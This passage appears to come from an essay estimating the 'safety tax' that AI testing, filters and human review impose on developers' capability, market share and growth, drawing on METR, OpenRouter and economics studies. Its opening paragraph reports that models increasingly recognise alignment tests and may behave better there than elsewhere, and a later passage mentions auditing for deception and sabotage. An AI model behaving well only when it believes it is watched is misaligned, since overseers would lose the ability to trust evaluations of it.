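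Testing also gets harder as models improve. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of them. By May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. One of METR's *Notes*, which covers 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, reports that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A model that can recognise an alignment test may behave better in it than it does elsewhere, so testers have to build more realistic settings, which takes longer.

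### What a delay costs in capability

While a developer holds back a finished model for testing, other models improve. How much they improve depends on how fast AI capability is growing, and METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of that growth. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time, measured by how many hours they take a human expert, not the model. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

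METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

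Suppose two developers finish training equally good models on the same day, each with a horizon of 40 hours. One releases its model at once, and the other tests for six weeks. If rivals keep to the trend, the best models on sale six weeks later will have a horizon of about 52 hours. The cautious developer's model goes on sale with a horizon 23% shorter than theirs:

1 − 2^(−42 days / 110 days) ≈ 0.23

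The next table repeats the calculation for other delays and for the slower and faster doubling times that METR estimated in January.

| Doubling time | Two-week delay | Six-week delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 5% behind | 14% | 28% |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 7% | 20% | 38% |
| 110 days (November 2026 figure) | 8% | 23% | 44% |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 10% | 28% | 51% |

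The November figure is slower than the fastest January figure, but METR changed its tasks in between, so the difference doesn't show that progress slowed.

The calculation uses only the doubling time, which is the more reliable part of METR's results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in either direction would put the loss from a six-week delay between about 21% and 26%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

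A longer time horizon on test tasks may be less of an advantage in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If customers' work resembles work inside those companies, a six-week delay sets a developer back by less than 23%.

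The pace of progress also varies by task. Progress on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. It did not speed up on the fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Cautious actors lose less ground by waiting in areas where rivals improve more slowly.

When AI development accelerates, a delay of the same length forgoes more progress. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, holding a model back for six weeks forgoes about as much progress as an eleven-week delay did before. The estimate uses Anthropic's capability index, and METR gets only 1.4 times when it includes all developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of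 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions.

A developer that tests every model for six weeks but keeps training the next one in the meantime stays six weeks behind. While the doubling time is constant, its products' time horizons stay 23% shorter than they would otherwise be, so its capability is lower but grows at the same rate. If the doubling time halved to 55 days, the same six weeks would make the horizons 41% shorter. Testing also slows growth if it delays work on the next model, as some of the proposed waits between generations would.

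### Human review of AI work

Firms that use AI also spend staff time on caution when they have people check its output. Code is the best-documented case. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google concludes that AI has automated some parts of its AI research and development without significantly speeding up the whole process.

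Much of the human work is needed because the AI can't yet do the job well enough alone, so that 88% doesn't measure the safety tax. In March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. A less-constrained firm that skipped human review would save its reviewers' time but accept many of those bad changes.

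A large rise in AI-written code doesn't necessarily overwhelm reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Reviewers may have kept up, or they may have looked at each change less closely and the code was good enough anyway. The reversal rate also misses any faults that nobody noticed.

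Review takes a larger share of a project's time as AI speeds up the rest of the work. Suppose that writing a piece of software takes 80 hours and checking it takes 20. A firm that skips the check finishes 1.25 times as fast. If AI makes the writing twice as fast and checking still takes 20 hours, the project takes 40 hours without the check and 60 with it, so the firm that skips it is 1.5 times as fast. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the project takes 8 hours without the check and 28 with it, and the firm that skips it is 3.5 times as fast.

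A constant amount of review is a level cost only while AI writes at the same speed. As long as AI gets faster at writing and people don't get faster at reviewing, the cautious firm's disadvantage grows, and review acts like a growth cost. The firm can limit this by having AI do some of the checking and reserving people for the riskiest changes, but it then has to trust the AI's checks.

### How the tax may change with capability

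Measurements of today's models may be a poor guide to the later costs of caution. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, proposes treating the safety tax as varying with how powerful a technology is. This reconciles two common ways of talking about AI safety, as a problem that researchers solve once and as an ongoing expense for developers. A technology could need heavy spending on safety at one level of capability and very little at another.

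Cotton-Barratt applies this idea to AI in *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), considering only the tax needed to avoid an existential catastrophe. He expects this tax to be low for the first systems that match people at research and strategic planning, because they could not easily build an independent base of power or take over an AI company unnoticed. He expects it to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. It should have fallen by the time AI is vastly more capable than people, because researchers and their AI systems should by then know how to build minds that think safely without much supervision.

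The height of the peak depends on what AI automates first. Developers need to devote a larger fraction of their effort to safety if AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, and a smaller fraction if the reverse happens. Cotton-Barratt thinks capability research is somewhat more likely to get the larger speedup, because it has clearer measures of success for an AI to work towards. He thinks a large imbalance is most plausible in the middle period, when AI may be superhuman in some fields of research but not others.

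The expected decline is uncertain. Will Aldred, commenting on the essay, gave only a 30–40% chance that, without special effort from its developers, superintelligent AI would be good enough at philosophy to avoid a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt replied that safety requires a more limited skill, which is reasoning well about factual questions that nobody can test yet. Developers could select for this skill by training AI on simpler problems whose answers they already know. But it is hard to test in advance whether skill on those problems would carry over to judging the safety of a new superintelligence.

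Cotton-Barratt's tax also differs from the ones researchers have measured so far, because it is the amount a developer would need to spend to be safe, not what current methods cost. A low measured cost could mean that safety requires little spending, or that developers are not yet doing enough. If he is right about the peak, a cautious developer will face its largest disadvantage when AI is advancing fastest.

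### Ranges and confidence

Adding up these costs would be misleading because they are measured in different units and some overlap. The table gives the plausible range for each.

| Cost | Range | Kind of cost | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability changed by safety training | From a gain to a loss of about 15 points in reasoning accuracy; probably a slight loss with good methods | Level cost, unless the loss grows with each generation | Moderate for research models, low for the best commercial ones |
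| Computing used by filters | 23.7% extra in 2025, probably around 1% in 2026 | Level cost | High for the 2025 figure, moderate for 2026; both from one developer |
| Requests refused by filters | 0.38% extra in 2025, 0.05% in 2026 | Level cost | High on average, low for specialist users |
| Developing safety measures | 5–20% of the base model's development cost | Level cost, or growth cost if it slows research | Low; one rough guess from 2022 |
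| Testing before release | At least one to two weeks for one evaluation | Delay | High for that evaluation, low for a full set of tests |
| Holding back a model for six weeks | Time horizon 14–28% shorter, 23% at the latest rate | Single delay, or level cost if every release waits | Moderate on test tasks, low for customers' work |
| Human review | Near zero where review pays for itself; a several-fold loss of speed if AI writes much faster than people check | Growth cost while AI keeps getting faster | Low; nobody has separated the safety part |

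## How cost and quality gaps move customers

Several of these burdens make a cautious developer's product slightly more expensive or worse but don't slow its improvement. In those cases, the developer's loss of market share depends on how readily its customers leave.

### From a price gap to a share of revenue

Economists measure that readiness by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When one product's price rises by 1% relative to another's, buyers cut their purchases of it by about σ% relative to the other. If σ is the same at every price, and the two products are otherwise equally attractive, then

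relative revenue = (relative price)^(1 − σ)

The exponent is 1 − σ rather than −σ because the higher-priced firm sells fewer units but gets more money for each. The table applies the formula to a cautious developer that charges 10% more than its only rival.

| Elasticity σ | Revenue relative to rival | Share of joint revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.91 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 41% |
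| 11 | 0.39 | 28% |
| Infinite (identical products) | 0 | 0% |

If the products are identical, buyers care only about price, and a seller that charges even 0.1% more loses all of them. A small safety tax is fatal only in markets close to that extreme. The newest safety filters probably add about 1% to the computing a model needs. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 11, a developer that raised its price by 1% would still have 91% of its rival's revenue.

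A quality gap has the same effect as a price gap if buyers compare what they get per dollar. A model that does 10% less useful work for the same price effectively costs 11% more.

A constant price gap lowers the cautious developer's market share to a new level, where it stays for as long as the gap lasts. At σ = 5, a 10% gap lowers the log-odds of that share by 0.38. Because customers take time to move, the decline can at first look like a continuing growth disadvantage.

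The developer can also match its rival's price, which keeps its customers but leaves it less profit to reinvest. It may have little choice for its cheapest models. The programmer Simon Willison lists both Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $0.50 per million output tokens.

Leike warns that a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, which implies that σ is high. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he assumes that every company starts with a roughly equally capable model, so customers who need an ability that alignment has weakened move to a rival. But σ would have to be about 25 for a 10% price gap to leave the more expensive firm with a tenth of its rival's revenue.

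We can't estimate σ from Leike's example, the image generator DALL·E 2. Its restrictions made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, rather than 10% worse for everyone. The products also differed in other ways, as he notes. Stable Diffusion, for example, was free to download.

### Switching costs and increasing returns

Suppose a customer pays a cautious developer $1.1 million a year and could get the same service elsewhere for $1 million. If adapting and retesting the customer's software would cost $150,000, switching saves money only if the price gap lasts more than eighteen months. A new customer has no switching cost and picks the cheaper service. Switching costs therefore help a cautious developer keep its existing customers, but they make it harder for one that arrives late to win customers from competitors. A six-week delay does the most harm when many customers are choosing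 their first supplier.

Some products also get better as more people use them. Customers' requests can show a developer where its model fails, and other companies write tools for whichever model is most popular. A simple way to represent these increasing returns is to let the ratio of the two firms' revenues, R, depend on what it was in the previous period:

R next period = (relative price)^(1 − σ) × R^β

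Here β is the strength of the feedback, and setting it to zero gives the earlier formula. If β is 0.5, a 10% price gap at σ = 5 eventually reduces relative revenue to 0.47 instead of 0.68. If β is 1, relative revenue falls by another 32% in every period, so the gap lowers its growth rate and not just its level. If the cautious developer later removes the price gap, shares eventually become equal again when β is below 1, but the rival's lead keeps growing when β is above 1.

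The market for language models doesn't appear to have very strong feedback. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the market's concentration index, the sum of the firms' squared percentage shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized firms to about five. Moderate feedback could still exist, since new firms were entering a fast-growing market at the same time.

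### How strongly manufacturing markets select

Economists have measured selection strength mostly in manufacturing. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) is the four-country analysis mentioned earlier, in which productivity accounted for only 14–19% of the variation in sales growth. It covers 36,144 firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2000 and 2007. Within each industry, it compares firms' sales growth with their productivity in the same year and the year before. Productivity here means value added (revenue minus the cost of all inputs except labour) per employee.

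In a typical industry, the coefficient on productivity was about 0.2 for the current year and about −0.2 for the previous year. A firm that had become 10% more productive since the previous year therefore grew about 2 percentage points faster. But a firm that was 10% more productive than its competitors in both years grew hardly any faster, because the two effects cancelled out. The level of productivity, separated from changes in it, accounted for only 0–3% of the variation in growth, depending on the country.

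This is roughly how a level cost works. A firm that becomes less efficient loses some sales once, then grows as fast as its rivals. The level of productivity did matter, though, in the US computer and electronics industry (coefficient 0.095), where a firm with a 10% productivity advantage grew about 0.9 percentage points a year faster. At that rate, its less efficient rival would take about 45 years to fall from half of their joint sales to 40%.

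The true effect of productivity could be even weaker. Dosi and colleagues expect that factors they left out, such as research spending, raise both productivity and growth and so exaggerate the link. But they also compare firms within very broad industries, which could hide strong selection among close competitors. As they point out, the Fiat 500 doesn't compete with the Audi A4, and neither competes with a Ferrari.

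An earlier study, *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010), used narrower industries and still found little selection among Italian firms (1991–2004) and French firms (1989–2004). They conclude that productivity typically explains less than 5% of the variation in growth, and most often less than 3%. Their index of how much productivity explains averages about 12%, which they treat as a share of the explained variation. By its formula, however, the index is a share of all variation, which would bring their result close to the later study's. Over periods of four or five years, the index averaged only 3–4%, and in about half of the industries the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

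Productivity was much more strongly linked to profit than to growth. More efficient firms earned higher margins but did not reliably grow faster. A safety tax might therefore mostly reduce a manufacturer's profits, and its customers might hardly notice.

### Why AI customers might move faster

Customers can change AI models far more easily than a factory can replace its machine tools. Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Its customers can switch models by changing one string of text in a program.

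Some customers let software choose a model for each request. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes this routing and gives an example in which a small model costs one twenty-fifth as much per token as a frontier model. Small and mid-sized models usually do as well as the best ones on simple tasks such as classification and short factual questions, so even a small price difference could shift many of these requests to a cheaper model. But routing could also reduce the business a cautious developer loses by refusing requests, because a customer could send only the refused requests elsewhere.

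More firms had started to use several models by 2025, but most still concentrated their use on one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports this from combined OpenRouter and Microsoft cloud data.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives the most detailed estimates of how fast customers move. After the available alternatives change, half of the eventual shift in usage happens within five and a half weeks. At that speed, about four fifths of the effect of a new price or quality gap would appear within three months. The paper attributes the delay to switching costs, which large customers recover within weeks but small ones may never recover.

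### What a capability gap costs

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much customers care about capability by comparing the weekly usage of 261 model versions on OpenRouter. After controlling for price, speed and developer, they found that a version one standard deviation more capable than another got about 15 times as much use.

One of their estimates uses a composite benchmark index, which lets us put a number on Leike's 10% tax. A model that scores 10% lower than its rival, at the same price, would get about 27% less use:

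0.9^3.00 ≈ 0.73

If the two models would otherwise have had equal shares, the weaker one's share falls from 50% to 42%. The elasticity formula gives the same result for a 10% quality gap at σ = 4. This is a large loss for a small difference in capability, though far from prohibitive if it happens once. A 10% lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model is 10% less useful.

We can use the same results to estimate the effect of delay. In programming, the average capability of the models in use rises by about one standard deviation a year, so a developer that is always six weeks behind would get about 30% less use than an otherwise equal rival. For trivia questions, where customers care much less about capability, it would get only about 7% less. These losses would stay the same size as long as progress continues at the same pace.

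A frontier model version loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks and 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival developers take about four fifths of what it loses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, but its share fell by three quarters within four weeks of Anthropic releasing the next version.

Customers stay with a developer longer than they stay with any one version of its model. When a release puts a developer ahead of the other leaders, its lead in capability halves in roughly 12 to 17 months. But the revenue it gains does not measurably decline within a year, because its later versions continue to earn that revenue. A cautious developer that misses a chance to take the lead could therefore miss out on revenue long after it has caught up technically.

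### What a price gap costs

Customers seem to react much less to price than to capability. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 1% higher price is associated with about 0.7% less use. If that were the whole effect, a developer could earn more by raising its price. Zhang and colleagues say the figure is likely low because more expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

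Other estimates are only slightly higher. Demirer and colleagues put the short-run elasticity just above one, and the commentary *Tokens Aren't Fungible* puts it at almost exactly one. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) gives an elasticity of only 1.11 across hosts of open-weight models, which any company with suitable computers can run. This is the most surprising figure because the product should be almost identical whoever runs it, so we might expect a more expensive host to lose nearly all its customers. But hosts also differ in speed and reliability, and some customers probably don't check prices every day.

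BestHub's *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, a summary of an OpenRouter study, reports the lowest figure, linking a 10% price cut to only 0.5–0.7% more use. The study itself, *State of AI* (2026), finds large differences between the groups that make up this average. Many hobbyists and automated pipelines move to cheap models, while customers with valuable work pay more for quality or stability.

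A temporary discount in August 2026 produced a much bigger response. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just cut the list price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, when customers seemed increasingly interested in price. OpenRouter then offered Luna at half the new price, according to its *GPT-5.6 Luna* page. Luna's daily usage rose 13.8-fold during the discounts, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Usage of Sol, the undiscounted model in the same family, rose 11%.

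If the price only halved, this implies an elasticity of about 3.8. The price fell tenfold from its level before OpenAI's own cut, however, and using that fall gives an elasticity of only 1.1. Luna was also a new model that customers were still discovering.

The next table shows what each estimate would mean for a developer that charges 10% more than an equally attractive rival.

| Source | Elasticity | Revenue relative to rival |
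|---|---|---|
| BestHub | 0.05–0.07 | 1.09 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.7 | 1.03 |
| *Tokens Aren't Fungible* | About 1 | 1.00 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Just above 1 | Just under 1.00 |
| *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| OpenRouter's discounts on Luna | 1.1 or 3.8, depending on the starting price | 0.99 or 0.77 |

Nearly all of these estimates rely on OpenRouter, so they are not fully independent. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market (Nagle and Yue, 2025), and its customers chose a service that makes switching easy. Large companies with negotiated contracts probably react more slowly to cost and quality gaps, but over several years they may react more strongly than short-run figures suggest.

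Nagle and Yue's findings also suggest that σ is far from infinite. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, accounted for 80% of the tokens even though they cost about six times as much as open ones. Customers pay part of that premium for better models, but Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 90% less than closed models with the same measured intelligence.

The Luna discounts also show how a rival can gain share without taking many customers. Luna and Terra, the mid-sized model in the same family, went from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on OpenRouter, yet usage of other companies' models rose slightly, so most of the growth was new use. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) similarly found that some new models mainly attract new users, while others replace competing models. After the discounts ended, many customers stayed, and average daily usage was even higher than before.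 OpenRouter credits this mostly to a few very large users, so it is weak evidence that a short-lived price gap usually has lasting effects.

### The market shares of AI companies

Company revenues don't show an obvious penalty for caution. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its securities filing. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was about $10 billion, almost three times its level a year earlier. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue rose from under 30% to 63%, in a year when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

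Part of the difference comes from accounting, because Anthropic counts sales through its partners in full. Axios reported in October 2026 that counting OpenAI's sales the same way had raised an estimate of its annualised revenue from about $50 billion to $70 billion. If OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by the same proportion, Anthropic's share would be about 55%.

Anthropic also may not be the more cautious of the two, given how fast it keeps developing stronger models. Its products may have sold well simply because they were better at programming, which makes up about half of the classified traffic on OpenRouter and is the use where capability matters most. The revenue figures show that a developer can refuse some customers and still grow very fast, but not how fast it would have grown if it had accepted them.

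xAI, which makes the Grok models, might seem a better test because its product rules are looser than those of its larger rivals. But Grok comes built into the social network X, so many people use it because it is already there. Growth in its use would be hard to credit to looser rules. A more useful comparison would follow one model's usage before and after a change in its rules, with its price and capability unchanged.

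### Caution as a selling point

Competition may even push developers towards some kinds of safety. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. He points to Petri, an automated auditor that uses realistic conversations to try to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour from a model. A second model scores the results. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress over 2025, and Rinehart names xAI as the exception.

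The improvement happened during intense competition, but that doesn't prove competition caused it. Automated auditing also gave developers a score to improve, which might have helped even a company with no rivals. Rinehart also doesn't show that customers paid more for the better-behaved models.

*State of AI* reports that users will pay more for a model that is significantly better or more trusted, and that developers hesitate to build on cheap open models that are not quite reliable. A company that lets an AI agent edit its code benefits directly if the agent doesn't delete files or lie about test results. If safety training makes the agent more dependable, it could win more customers than the cost of the training drives away.

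Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people. A filter that stops someone from getting help with a chemical weapon is worth a great deal to the possible victims, but it doesn't help a company process its invoices. A less-constrained developer could sell an equally dependable agent without the filter. The company would have reason to prefer the filtered agent only if it worried about its own reputation or legal liability.

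## Reinvestment and AI that speeds up AI research

A cautious developer that absorbs the cost of such a filter instead of raising prices has less to spend on next year's chips and researchers. If it finances its growth from profit, a fixed proportional cost slows its growth every year.

### How a thinner margin compounds

A firm that expands only out of its own profit grows at the rate

growth rate = fraction of profit reinvested × return on capital

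Return on capital is a year's profit divided by the value of everything the firm has invested. Suppose a firm with $10 billion of capital takes in $10 billion a year and keeps $2 billion as profit. Its return is 20%, and if it reinvests all of its profit, it grows by 20% a year. A cautious rival of the same size spends an extra 5% of its revenue on safety, so it earns $1.5 billion and grows by 15%. The cautious firm's share of their combined revenue would fall from 50% to 40% within ten years.

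The gap in growth rates equals the extra cost as a fraction of revenue (here 5%), times revenue per dollar of capital (here 1), times the fraction of profit reinvested (here all of it). The profit margin doesn't affect the gap, but it determines what fraction of its growth the cautious firm gives up. An extra cost of 5% of revenue cuts growth by a quarter for a firm with a 20% margin and by half for a firm with a 10% margin.

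By this measure, the newest safety filters are cheap. If serving customers takes half of a developer's revenue, the 1% of extra computing that the filters need costs 0.5% of revenue. At that rate, the same fall from 50% to 40% would take about 97 years.

The formula also assumes that each new dollar of capital earns as much as the last. If returns diminish, a firm that reinvests less eventually stops falling further behind and stays smaller by a fixed percentage. Suppose that doubling a firm's capital raises its profit by only 41%. If the firm reinvests 10% less than its rival would at the same size, it ends up 19% smaller than the rival and stays there. Diminishing returns like these may explain why the more efficient French and Italian manufacturers earned higher margins but did not reliably grow faster. They may also have paid the extra profit out to their owners.

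### Money from investors

Leading AI developers don't fit the formula well, because much of the money they spend doesn't come from profit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but outside investment pays for most of their spending. Their budgets therefore depend more on what investors expect than on what customers pay now.

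This protects a cautious developer from a temporary fall in its profit margins, because investors can value the firm on its later profits, but it gives less protection from a permanent fall. If investors expect the firm's profits to be 10% lower for good, they should value it at about 10% less, so selling the same fraction of its shares raises about 10% less money. Investors might also widen a small lead by backing whichever company has the most impressive model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, outsiders can't yet measure how better models affect developers' financing costs.

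Revenue still matters, since it pays for computing directly and gives investors a reason to pay for more. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. The total sped up because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, became a larger part of it, while OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold. The individual companies' growth was not speeding up. Anthropic has since slowed to 45% growth in the third quarter of 2026, which would be 4.4-fold over a year.

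### Growth that speeds up with size

With a constant return on capital, a big firm grows no faster than a small one. But if size or capability raises the growth rate itself, even a small lead widens on its own. Tom Davidson examines this case for countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative.

Davidson imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do both mental and physical work. A country can already invest its output in machines, but it can't use it to make more workers. With AGI and robots it could, and the extra labour would produce more output to invest. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. In his model, a country's output after t years is

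Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. The table follows two countries that start at 1.0 and 0.9, with k equal to 0.1 a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Growth rates | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 10% and 9% | 47% |
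| 5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 20% and 16% | 45% |
| 9 | 10 | 4.7 | 100% and 47% | 32% |
| 9.9 | 100 | 8.3 | 1,000% and 83% | 8% |

If both actors grew exponentially at the same rate, the follower would have kept its 47% share. Here it loses two percentage points in the first five years and 24 in the last eleven months.

The follower never falls further behind in time. It starts where the leader was 1.1 years earlier and follows the same path, so it reaches every size exactly 1.1 years after the leader did. But the leader multiplies its output by a larger factor in each successive 1.1 years, so the ratio between them grows without limit. If the follower is L years behind and the leader is currently growing at rate g, then

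follower's output / leader's output = 1 / (1 + gL)

A country that starts level with the leader and then pauses for six weeks (0.115 years) is only about 1% smaller than the leader while the leader is growing at about 10% a year. When the leader's growth rate reaches 1,000%, the same pause leaves the country at less than half the leader's size, even if it never pauses again.

No real economy could follow this path to the end, because the leader's output becomes infinite in year ten. Davidson expects that the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would then catch up. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use it to take something the others couldn't get back. His example is the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

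### Trade, self-sufficiency and half of world output

The model treats each country as if it grew entirely from its own resources. But countries that trade benefit from one another's output, so bigger trading blocs grow faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson accepts this objection and concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States could reach that share through a lead in AI, much as Britain's share rose in the industrial revolution, and that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

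Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on specialised suppliers in many countries, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what those suppliers know. Davidson replies that if a sudden break cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still do so. It could use the threat of a break to negotiate favourable terms of trade, or it could separate gradually. If output eventually doubles within weeks, a few weeks of slower growth would matter little.

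This reply works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. Suppose a country produces 60% of world output, and the break cuts its output to a third of the former level. The rest of the world kept more of the chip supply chain, so its output falls only to two thirds. The country then produces only 43% of world output and no longer meets the condition it was relying on.

Davidson's full condition is therefore demanding. The leader must have more than half of world output, be willing to give up some output for a while, and be able to stop others from copying its technology, which he considers the hardest part. He also asks whether a bloc would fear setting a precedent, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government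 could stop its own economy from splitting.

The model also implies that a large bloc could accept some safety tax without losing share. If caution lowers the bloc's growth rate by the fraction τ at any given size, it keeps its share as long as (1 − τ) times its own output is at least as large as the rest of the world's. With 60% of world output it can accept a tax of up to 33%, and with 55% up to 18%. With exactly half, any tax eventually reduces its share to nearly zero. Under ordinary exponential growth, by contrast, a cautious actor loses share to any faster-growing rival, even if it starts with 60% of world output.

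Davidson thinks a single company outgrowing the world is unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a near-monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which owns about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion, it would reach $512 trillion after nine doublings. To get there before a rival caught up in AI nine months later, it would have to double its factories and robots every month. Davidson had estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, but he later added that faster doubling is more plausible if AI research speeds up sharply first.

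### How much AI already speeds up AI research

An AI developer can have this kind of feedback loop without robots or half of world output, because better models help its researchers build the next ones. It can also use a new model internally before anyone else has it.

The best public measurement of this effect is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis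 of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it might soon meet the threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

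Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling overall AI progress requires a much larger speed-up of researchers. Progress comes partly from more computing and partly from better algorithms. If each had contributed half, and computing growth doesn't accelerate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for some causes other than AI, Cotra puts the speed-up in algorithms at two- to threefold. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

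Estimates based on researchers' output are more modest. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming the code was as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

By OpenAI's count, its agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the preceding six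 months. By mid-August, the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. The company warns that the pace of research probably won't rise as fast as this measure of effort.

Google, by contrast, found in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its research. Decrypt reported that the internal capability index of its laboratory, Google DeepMind, had risen at a steady rate, and that the company credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing and investment. But The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains. His remark, made in an interview, is weaker evidence than the index, although he may have meant work that the October figures didn't cover. If AI has sped up Anthropic's research but not Google's,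 how well a developer uses its own AI could affect its growth more than most of the safety measures studied so far.

### What keeps an acceleration going

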